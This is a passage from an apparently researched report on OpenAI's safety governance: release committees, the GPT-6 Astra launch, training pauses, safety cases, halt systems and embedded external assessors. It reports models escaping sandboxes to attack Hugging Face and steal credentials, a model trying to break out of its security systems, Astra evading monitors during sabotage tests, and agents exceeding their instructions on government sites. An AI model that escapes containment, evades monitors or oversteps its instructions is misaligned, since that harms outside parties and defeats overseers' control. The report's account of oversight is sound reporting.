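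The committee was poorly designed for overruling the chief executive. If Altman had approved the biology model against his staff's advice, he would have sat on the committee that reviewed his decision, along with five people who worked for him. But the employees knew the models well, and a committee without them would depend more on what the company told it.

In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Zico Kolter became its chair, and the other members were also outside directors. Altman left the committee, and an OpenAI spokesperson declined to tell Obsolete why. The company said the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety.

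The Safety and Security Committee's power to hold back a release depended on OpenAI's own announcement until October 2025, when the company changed its corporate structure. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have challenged the change in court. They agreed not to oppose it in return for several safety conditions. The committee remains part of the nonprofit Foundation and can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

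The agreements also keep Kolter off the company's board but allow him to attend its meetings. This makes him independent of the directors and lets him hear about a planned launch when they do. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had. But OpenAI could previously have withdrawn those powers on its own, and it would now have to answer to two state governments if it did.

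The committee therefore has more power than the April 2025 framework gives it. The framework lets the committee review decisions but leaves reversing them to the board. Kolter's committee could stop the release of the biology model if it thought the model was too dangerous, even if the model met every rule.

Timing limits this power. A committee of part-time directors needs to learn about a dispute before the launch and have someone explain the evidence. After the launch, it could still order the company to withdraw a model that runs on OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI had published the weights, however, the committee could not recall the copies people already had.

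### Officers with formal duties

In May 2026, OpenAI published another set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to comply with a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, applying to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. But OpenAI has set no thresholds for manipulation and prefers to watch for it after release, so this part is unlikely to hold back a model.

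The new rules refer back to the Preparedness Framework for release decisions. OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The biology model would also face much the same test under both documents, because the second of the three biology tiers repeats the framework's wording for "high."

The document lists the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the Safety Advisory Group, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership, but only as people and groups who may propose changes to it. The legal department must oversee updates, and important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The company must publish the reasons for important changes within 30 days.

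By the end of July, both team heads on this list and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group had left their posts. Safety Systems had an interim head, but OpenAI had named no successor at Preparedness. That vacancy has little effect on the new rules, because the head of Preparedness could only propose changes, and everyone else on the list still can. The document also makes two legal entities, one in the United States and one in Ireland, responsible for complying with the law, and they keep those duties when an executive leaves.

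A vacancy at the head of the Safety Advisory Group is more serious, because the chair makes the group's final decisions when needed and coordinates with leadership in an emergency. The rules do not provide for a deputy. If OpenAI left the post vacant, a disagreement among the members might go unresolved, and the chief executive could release a model without waiting for them.

If a rule required the chair's signature, no covered model could go on sale until someone filled the post. OpenAI would then have a strong reason to fill it quickly, but perhaps also to choose someone inclined to sign. An interim chair who could sign would be in a weak position, because leadership could make the appointment permanent or give the job to someone else.

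### Releases that OpenAI has delayed

In July 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would delay a model whose weights it planned to publish, writing that the company needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI released the model in August and reported that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed tests of a version deliberately trained for misuse. The group concluded that even this version did not reach "high" capability in biology or cybersecurity. The group therefore had a documented role in clearing the model, but there is no public evidence that it asked for the delay.

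In 2026, OpenAI also paused its own employees' access to a model built for long tasks. Staff with limited access had seen the model fail in ways that earlier tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company added new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access. In its summary, OpenAI does not attribute the pause to the Safety Advisory Group or any other body.

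The most important case is GPT-6 Astra. On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity capabilities in the model, and it explained this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1 it confirmed the "critical" grade and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It released the model on September 3.

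The evidence for the grade was strong. In tests against a well-protected browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web page. OpenAI also built a test from 20 recent, serious flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in browsers such as Chrome. Astra exploited known flaws and also found and used two new ones.

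The release depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, which is harder to judge. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In 56% of cases in another test, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers at first.

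OpenAI relied partly on monitoring Astra's written reasoning, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this had become harder. When researchers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient as a whole, but someone else could have asked for another month of work based on the same results.

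Since April 2025, OpenAI's rules have made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging a model's risks and the chief executive responsible for deciding whether to release it. TNW wrote that before the changes at Preparedness, a named team "owned that call" when a model reached a critical threshold. That was roughly true in 2023, when the team kept the risk grades, but not under the 2025 rules. OpenAI's posts about Astra use "we" throughout and mention neither the group nor the chief executive. If the company followed its rules, the group reviewed the evidence, probably soon after losing its longtime chair, and Altman or someone he had designated approved the launch.

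OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that can block a model's release to the company's own staff. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before its public release. These checks can stop a dangerous model sooner if the people who run them can refuse to pass it.

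No public record shows the Safety and Security Committee delaying or stopping a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may have persuaded executives to wait without giving an order, or it may have approved every model it saw.

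## Who can stop a training run

The power to hold back a release matters only once a model is nearly ready for customers. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, when there was no release to hold back. OpenAI then paused some of its training twice in three months. Who ordered those pauses is the best available evidence of who had authority over safety after the July reorganization.

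### Harm before release

A model learning to program or find security flaws has to run code and use software tools during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards high-scoring attempts at a task. It does this in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from other computers. If the sandbox fails, the model can act on real systems months before anyone decides whether to sell it.

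A model at this stage may also behave worse than the finished product. OpenAI pointed out in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training.

OpenAI's written rules cover development less fully than release. The Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model graded "high," but requires them during development only for a model graded "critical." The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, mainly covers models already on the market. It covers models used inside the company only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

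### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI, the test involved roughly 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working without supervision. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

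The framework's requirement for models in development did not cover these agents. Astra, the first model OpenAI graded "critical," was not involved, so the models that attacked Hugging Face must have had a lower grade. A rule that depends on a model's grade gives little protection if a model with a lower grade can do this much damage.

After further tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. Its own research therefore ran with weaker protection than its customers' work. The company had focused its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

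### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI announced a training pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had already finished one part of it, a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on its latest models while it strengthened its research environments. It was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have "critical" abilities in cybersecurity.

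| What OpenAI stopped or held back in 2026 | Start | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face attack | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After the attack; exact date not public | After two weeks |
| Internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | August 7 | As each project met the rules; many were still waiting on August 18 |
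| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | By August 18 | August 28 |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | September 20 | October 1 |

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) stressed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Some training did continue throughout August, but the pause was substantial. OpenAI held back its largest run until the end of the month and wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

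The September pause was broader. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to an event on September 20, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment. In November, OpenAI dated the pause from that day, so it seems to have stopped the work five days before it told the public on September 25. Press coverage at first connected the pause with incidents involving government websites, which were probably not the cause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites.

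OpenAI said it would resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again as AI developed. It restarted on October 1. Three weeks later it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

### Who gave the orders

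OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly who ordered either pause. In its August 18 post, it did not name any executive, committee or safety team as making or recommending the decision. The reports on the September pause attribute it only to the company.

Two people explained the August pause in public. *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* quotes an X post in which Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime." Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, discussed the new monitoring in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Explaining the pause does not mean they decided on it, but neither man leads a safety team. These accounts do not mention Mia Glaese, who had taken charge of the safety teams a month earlier, or Saachi Jain, who ran Safety Systems under her.

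The Astra restrictions of August 7 are the easiest to trace, because a published rule required them. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios it would slow Astra's development as the framework requires. If the company followed its usual procedure, the Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards and Altman or a designee approved them. But no published rule required the two-week pause in training other models or the September pause, so someone with enough authority must have chosen to order them.

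Whoever ordered the pauses was probably senior, because the runs belonged to Mark Chen's research organization and stopping the largest of them meant leaving very expensive chips idle or reassigning them. A request from Jain might have been enough to persuade Chen or Altman, but they could also have acted on the advice of security engineers, who had the most repairs to do. The pauses prove that OpenAI's leaders would stop costly work after the merger, but not that a safety team could make them do it.

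In September, OpenAI made a general commitment to "slow or stop the development or deployment" of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, announced this in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), but did not specify who would decide that the safeguards were insufficient. At a staff meeting around the same time, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Such an agreement would make stopping easier, because competitors could not use the time to get ahead, but each company would still need someone with the power to stop its own runs.

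### A veto over training

OpenAI came closer to an answer on September 28, while the second pause was still in force. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspired to make this documentation a full safety case, but doubted that it could yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. Those industries have long used safety cases, whereas *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about them for frontier AI as "nascent."

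The documentation has to cover three kinds of protection. Suppose OpenAI wants to train a model to repair software. Its staff would argue that the training makes the model unlikely to attack other computers, that the sandbox would contain any attack, and that monitoring would catch the attack if the sandbox failed. If each protection failed once in a hundred attempts, and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. But a model capable of escaping a sandbox may also be able to evade a monitor, so the real risk could be much higher. The reviewers have to judge how far each protection depends on the others.

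*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the review procedure in more detail. A second staff member looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee has access to the documents.

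If OpenAI applies these guidelines as written, the head of safety can stop a training run, a power no earlier safety leader is known to have held. Johannes Heidecke reported directly to Altman in 2025, but there is no public evidence that he could stop a run. Jain, presumably the head of safety the guidelines refer to, ranks lower than Heidecke did but could block a run even if Chen and Pachocki both wanted it.

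The veto may be less secure than it sounds. Jain reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen, and a head of safety who blocks an important run has to go on working for managers who wanted it. Those managers could respond by making a better safety case, which is how the procedure should work, or by finding a more agreeable head of safety. It's also unclear whether Altman can overrule a veto. OpenAI described the rules as initial guidelines and was reportedly still putting them into practice when it published them.

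The guidelines also make the senior leader in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in the leader's performance reviews. That gives the leader a reason to prevent incidents, but also to describe any that occur as minor. OpenAI partly guards against such understatement by promising to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents and by letting employees request records of what the model did.

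### Stopping a run in time

In August, OpenAI gave the staff who receive monitoring alerts the power to stop a training run after it has started. A veto before training does not help much if a model misbehaves during the run. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

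This arrangement stops a run unless the people who want to continue it can show that the danger isn't real, so a researcher on duty at night does not have to convince an executive that it is. OpenAI did not explain what happens if the three teams disagree, but requiring a conclusive answer should favor stopping. Under the September guidelines, the run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

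Even in an hour, a thousand copies of a model that each take one action every ten seconds would take 360,000 actions. By November, according to OpenAI, a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, in which time the same copies would take 3,500 actions. But the 35 seconds begin with the order, so a fast stop helps only if the monitors or the staff have already noticed the problem. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

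OpenAI needed a better way to carry out an order to stop a model. TechSpot reported in its headline that the company's "kill switch failed" in the September incident. If so, the authority to stop the model was not enough, because the order did not take effect. OpenAI introduced Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads," on November 9, according to its *Safety* news page. Control Room is probably the central system that OpenAI described nine days later.

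The safety case adds to the reviews before staff use and before release, so OpenAI can now hold back a model at three points. The 2025 framework concentrated on the review before release. OpenAI has described the reviewers in detail only for the safety case.

OpenAI also estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. The company has not said whose computing budget this comes from. If it comes from each research team's own allowance, researchers will have a reason to ask for less monitoring.

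### Assessors inside the company

All of these people work for OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against the people who control them; Transluce, which studies the behavior of AI agents; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings.

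Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They want to know whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can elicit them, whether they happen when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether they would be visible in a model's reasoning. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task for Transluce, six weeks of on-site work to find out how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for higher scores.

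On September 12, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's assessors may have substantive conversations only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI first.

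These limits matter because documents seldom include everything that worries the people who wrote them. An engineer may know that a test passed only on the third attempt, or that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots." An engineer who needs the company's approval to speak is less likely to mention such things, especially since OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

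OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the program, wrote that the assessors had "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" OpenAI's researchers use. Both sides may be right, since an assessor can have excellent access to a model but very little access to the people who decide what to do with it.

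In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of organizations and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but agreed that the program did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented the program as fulfilling a different commitment, under an agreement with the White House. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company had committed to employee-like access and had begun working with embedded evaluators.

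There is no sign that the assessors can stop a run. Their influence comes from what they publish, and OpenAI's principles for them include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but a warning about a current run may appear after the run has finished. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers should at least be able to find out if OpenAI refuses it something important.

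### A team or a procedure

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a December 2023 passage in which OpenAI promised a team of specialists for the technical side of safety and a formal structure for making decisions. By late 2026 the structure had grown considerably, while OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the Preparedness team still existed. That dispute might matter less if the decision-making procedure is good enough.

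Procedures have some advantages over teams. An automatic pause works at any hour and does not depend on whether the head of a team gets on with the head of research. It also remains in place when staff resign, which matters at a company that lost or moved several safety leaders in a single month. Because OpenAI has published parts of the procedure, an assessor or a board member can check whether it was followed in a particular case.

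The guidelines call for monitors that reliably catch known kinds of misbehavior, but someone has to discover the unknown kinds, and a team is better at that. For example, the failures that led OpenAI to pause staff access to its long-running model were discovered through use rather than tests. A team with its own leader can also pursue a suspicion for months and bring it to executives before there is an alert.

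However, the Hugging Face attack is a reason not to expect too much from a safety team. When OpenAI disclosed the attack, Preparedness still had its own head, Dylan Scandinaro, and Alignment and Safety Systems also had leaders, but none of the three teams had closed the gap in monitoring. Closing it may not have been their job, but that would mean the three teams had left important safety work unassigned.

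The new procedure could develop similar gaps. Each new model may misbehave in new ways, so someone has to update the monitors, decide which runs need a safety case and check that the halt system still works. OpenAI wrote in September that it was developing a framework to codify the practices, but it did not say who would maintain them. The Safety Advisory Group already oversees the Preparedness Framework and would be a natural choice, if it has a permanent chair. Otherwise the work may fall to the research managers whose runs the procedure delays.

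## The company's reasons and the accounts of insiders

Since 2024, OpenAI has usually explained its safety reorganizations by saying that safety work should happen closer to the people who build the models. It gave this reason when it dissolved Superalignment, and Mark Chen and Greg Brockman gave versions of it for the changes of summer 2026. Several former employees say the company takes too little care, whichever department its safety staff belong to. Nearly everyone on both sides has had money, a job or a reputation at stake, which affects how much to trust their accounts.

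### The argument for integration

OpenAI has not set out its argument in full, but its statements fit together roughly like this:

1. Training largely determines how safely a model behaves, so safety work has to happen during training.
2. A separate safety team sees the model too late to change much.
3. The people who build the models know best how they work and what could go wrong.
4. Safety staff keep their influence when they move under research managers.
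5. Therefore, moving them there makes the models safer.

OpenAI has publicly defended the claims about training and timing, most clearly in Chen's July 2026 memo. It has said very little about whether safety staff keep their influence, although the conclusion depends on this because a researcher who notices a problem early still needs someone to act on it.

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users is good evidence that safety has to be part of training, because the fault came largely from the reward signals. But training improves whatever the trainers measure. Suppose safety researchers write 100 questions to test whether a model admits failing at a task, and then use them in training. The model passes 98 of them, but only 70 of 100 new questions written by colleagues who took no part in the training. The first score mostly measured how well the model had learned the first set.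 Someone therefore has to keep some tests away from the trainers. OpenAI could arrange that within a single organization, and it has never proposed giving up checks on finished models. Still, the need for separate tests means that the case for making safety part of training supports placing only some of the safety staff among the trainers.

Chen's point about timing is also partly right. In April 2025, the expert testers noticed that something was off only when the update was nearly ready to launch. But a separate team can start early. Under the 2023 rules, Preparedness had its own head and was supposed to test models before, during and after training. In November 2026, OpenAI let four outside organizations, whose staff don't report to Chen, examine its work from inside the company. A defender of integration could reply that formal access is a poor substitute for working next to the trainers,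 who hear about an odd result before anyone writes it up. The outside assessors are limited in whom they may talk to, which supports that reply.

The people who build the models know things that outsiders don't. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues mention that Tomek Korbak tried to find out why models of Astra's class had become harder to monitor. An outsider could hardly have done this work without knowing how OpenAI had trained those models.

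Knowing a model well can also make people more worried about it. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay on the dangers of faster AI progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Willison (2026) quotes him as writing that the idea of racing forward "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in what is at stake. Pachocki's opinion matters in practice because he is reportedly one of the people who can veto a training run under the September guidelines.

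An engineer can understand a model in detail without knowing how to run a dangerous operation safely. Airlines and chemical plants have learned a lot about fatigue, checklists and reporting near misses, and little of it depends on knowing how a neural network learns. OpenAI could hire people with this experience to work in its research teams alongside the engineers who build its models.

The claim that safety staff keep their influence is the hardest to defend. The best evidence for it is that, after the July merger, OpenAI stopped expensive training and then published guidelines that reportedly give the head of safety a veto over training runs. Constantin reported that the company also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra around the beginning of October because the model had failed the company's safety tests.

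Outsiders do not know whose judgment decided any of these cases, though. A research manager who agrees with the safety staff will stop a launch under any structure, so the staff's influence is tested only when the manager disagrees. OpenAI's supporters can answer that safety staff had little formal power to lose by moving, but this is a weak defense of the claim because it concedes they had little influence to keep.

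Even if all four premises were true, they would not justify every reorganization, because they concern people who study or test models. Moving closer to model training would not have helped AGI Readiness advise executives on subjects such as regulation, or helped Mission Alignment explain the company's purpose.

### Leaders leaving, routine changes and streamlining

OpenAI gave other reasons for closing those two teams, and press reports added another for the changes at Preparedness.

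| Reason | Where it came up | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| The leader chose to leave | AGI Readiness, 2024 | Miles Brundage confirmed it in writing, but it does not explain why he had no successor |
| Routine reorganization | Mission Alignment, 2026 | Little, because OpenAI has not named the members' new jobs |
| Streamlining before a share sale | Preparedness, 2026 | Staff numbers and costs, if OpenAI publishes them for investors |
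| Closer integration with research | Superalignment, 2024; the safety teams, 2026 | How early safety staff see each model and how many problems they fix, if OpenAI publishes this |

Of the reasons for the reorganizations, a leader's decision to leave is the easiest to confirm but explains the least. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela also chose to step down as head of Preparedness, and OpenAI eventually filled the post again.

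Departures outside the safety teams give some support to the idea that the changes of 2026 were routine. In about a month that summer, OpenAI also lost Sam Altman's deputy, its former chief operating officer and its chief revenue officer. But it was quicker to replace its chief revenue officer than its safety leaders. Axios reported that the company had already appointed Dali Rajic, from the security company Wiz, to the revenue post. It had no direct replacement for its head of ethics or for its chief futurist, whose post dealt with the long-term effects of AI.

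Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a report linking the change at Preparedness to streamlining before OpenAI goes public. The change probably did not save much money, since nobody appears to have lost a job, so OpenAI may instead have wanted a simpler structure. A source told Axios that Brockman was getting involved at every level of the company that summer to build a leadership team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses.

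The share sale could eventually make some of these reasons easier to check. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe its main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. OpenAI has had no comparable duty when its spokespeople explain reorganizations to journalists.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned around the start of October 2026, after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Xu. This work put him in a good position to compare the company's written rules with its daily practice.

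In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that the company's "culture is broken." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relayed his main argument from TechCrunch. In his description, OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment" amounts to trial and error, because the company finds problems as they arise and then strengthens its safeguards. Robinson thought this approach would inevitably produce occasional failures and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable."

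Such a company could be in trouble even if it learned from every mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has eight failures in its first year and each does $1 million of damage. Because it learns from them, the number of failures halves every year. But its models also become more capable, so each failure does ten times as much damage as one the year before. Total damage rises from $8 million in the first year to $40 million in the second, $200 million in the third, and $1 billion in the fourth, when there is only one failure.

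Robinson's model of a better approach was the nuclear power plant, with its "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Engadget). Redundancy means that if one safeguard fails, others can still prevent an accident, so one person's mistake should not cause a disaster. Robinson wrote that AI companies don't know how to work like this "but other people do," which contradicts the idea that the companies building AI have most of the knowledge needed to make it safe.

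OpenAI argued for trial and error in a 2025 document, *How We Think About Safety and Alignment*. It said that AI advances through a series of gradually more useful systems, so lessons from one help make the next one safe. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the document was strong if one accepted its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

Trial and error works if the next failure resembles earlier ones and is small enough to recover from. OpenAI took only days to recover from the update that made its model flatter users, but it is less clear that a company could count on recovering when models break into other companies' computers. Robinson's comparison with nuclear power has a weakness too, because engineers understand reactors well enough to list most of the ways they can fail, and nobody can yet do this for a frontier model. Some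 of its failures will become known only when people use it, however careful its developers are.

A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Less than a week before Robinson's essay came out, OpenAI had cited nuclear power as an example in its plan for safety cases, so the two sides partly agree on what good practice looks like. Robinson complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and so fails to take enough care, according to *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Deccan Chronicle. He did not blame his former colleagues, whom he called smart and hardworking.

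Xu reported that Robinson also thought the problem went deeper than particular rules or laws. If he is right, it matters less which department safety teams belong to, because staff facing the same launch dates will be just as rushed anywhere in the company.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni at about the time Robinson resigned. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not describe any of them (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over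 AI risks*, ABC News, 2026).

The three answered in an open letter and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had given a reason only orally, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

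Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had received the access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she said, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, board members and top executives knew about this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

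The accounts differ mainly on whether the conduct broke a rule. The three do not deny the contacts with outsiders or the opened email. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the three say conduct that was normal in September became grounds for dismissal in October. OpenAI could do much to settle this by publishing the policies and their dates, which would not reveal the information it accuses the three of mishandling. It may have legal reasons not to discuss individual employees, but those are unlikely to prevent it from publishing general rules.

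The researchers' account is somewhat more credible because it includes specific details that OpenAI could contradict if it had the documents to do so. But they are describing their own conduct, and people who break a rule often think of what they did as normal. Wang's explanation is the easiest to verify, since a request to the IT department and a message to an executive would both leave records.

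On September 1, The Information published an article, based on a leak, about concerns over the monitoring of Astra. The three deny being its source and say it damaged their efforts to limit the development of models that people cannot monitor. They also mention a rumor about a shared memo to the board, which OpenAI had never raised with them. The leak may have prompted the company's investigation, but OpenAI has not said so.

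Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, took a position between the two. According to Xu, he did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought OpenAI had said too little about what kind of information the three had mishandled, and that this determined whether such a drastic and potentially damaging step was justified. His view deserves some weight because he had often defended the company and had testified at its trial in May.

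The case had a precedent. In April 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported two dismissals. One was that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covered his side of the story that June. Aschenbrenner said he had sent a document about safety to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he considered sensitive. Two cases in two and a half years suggest that contact with outside experts is risky for OpenAI's safety researchers if the rules about it are vague, but they do not prove that OpenAI punishes safety work.

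The three wrote that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak, and they worried that OpenAI would use it as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI did not stop working with METR, which was among the outside organizations it invited in November. The fear among colleagues is harder to check, because frightened employees are unlikely to say so in public.

Korbak learned of the dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, and a security guard then took Korbak's badge and led Korbak out. A safety researcher would normally expect the head of safety to pass on a warning and protect the person who gave it. The three addressed their letter to bodies outside that management chain, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. None of these bodies appears to have replied publicly.

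At the end of October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause in place until there was independent oversight, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. It is unclear which pause they meant, since OpenAI had resumed the training it stopped in September about a month before the letter.

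### Fears about unreleased models

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

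"Many" could mean thirty people or a thousand, and the report does not show how many of them work on safety. But it does suggest that OpenAI's reorganizations are not the main source of the fear, because Anthropic's employees had the same worry even though its safety teams did not go through the same changes. A shared problem more likely comes from the models or from how fast the companies are building them. OpenAI's structure may still affect whether its leaders hear about these fears and how quickly they respond.

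OpenAI's response also did not address the risks of unreleased models. Slower releases protect customers, but a model can escape from a test even if it is never sold. Axios described models that were hard to control inside the company, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use.

### What former employees could safely say

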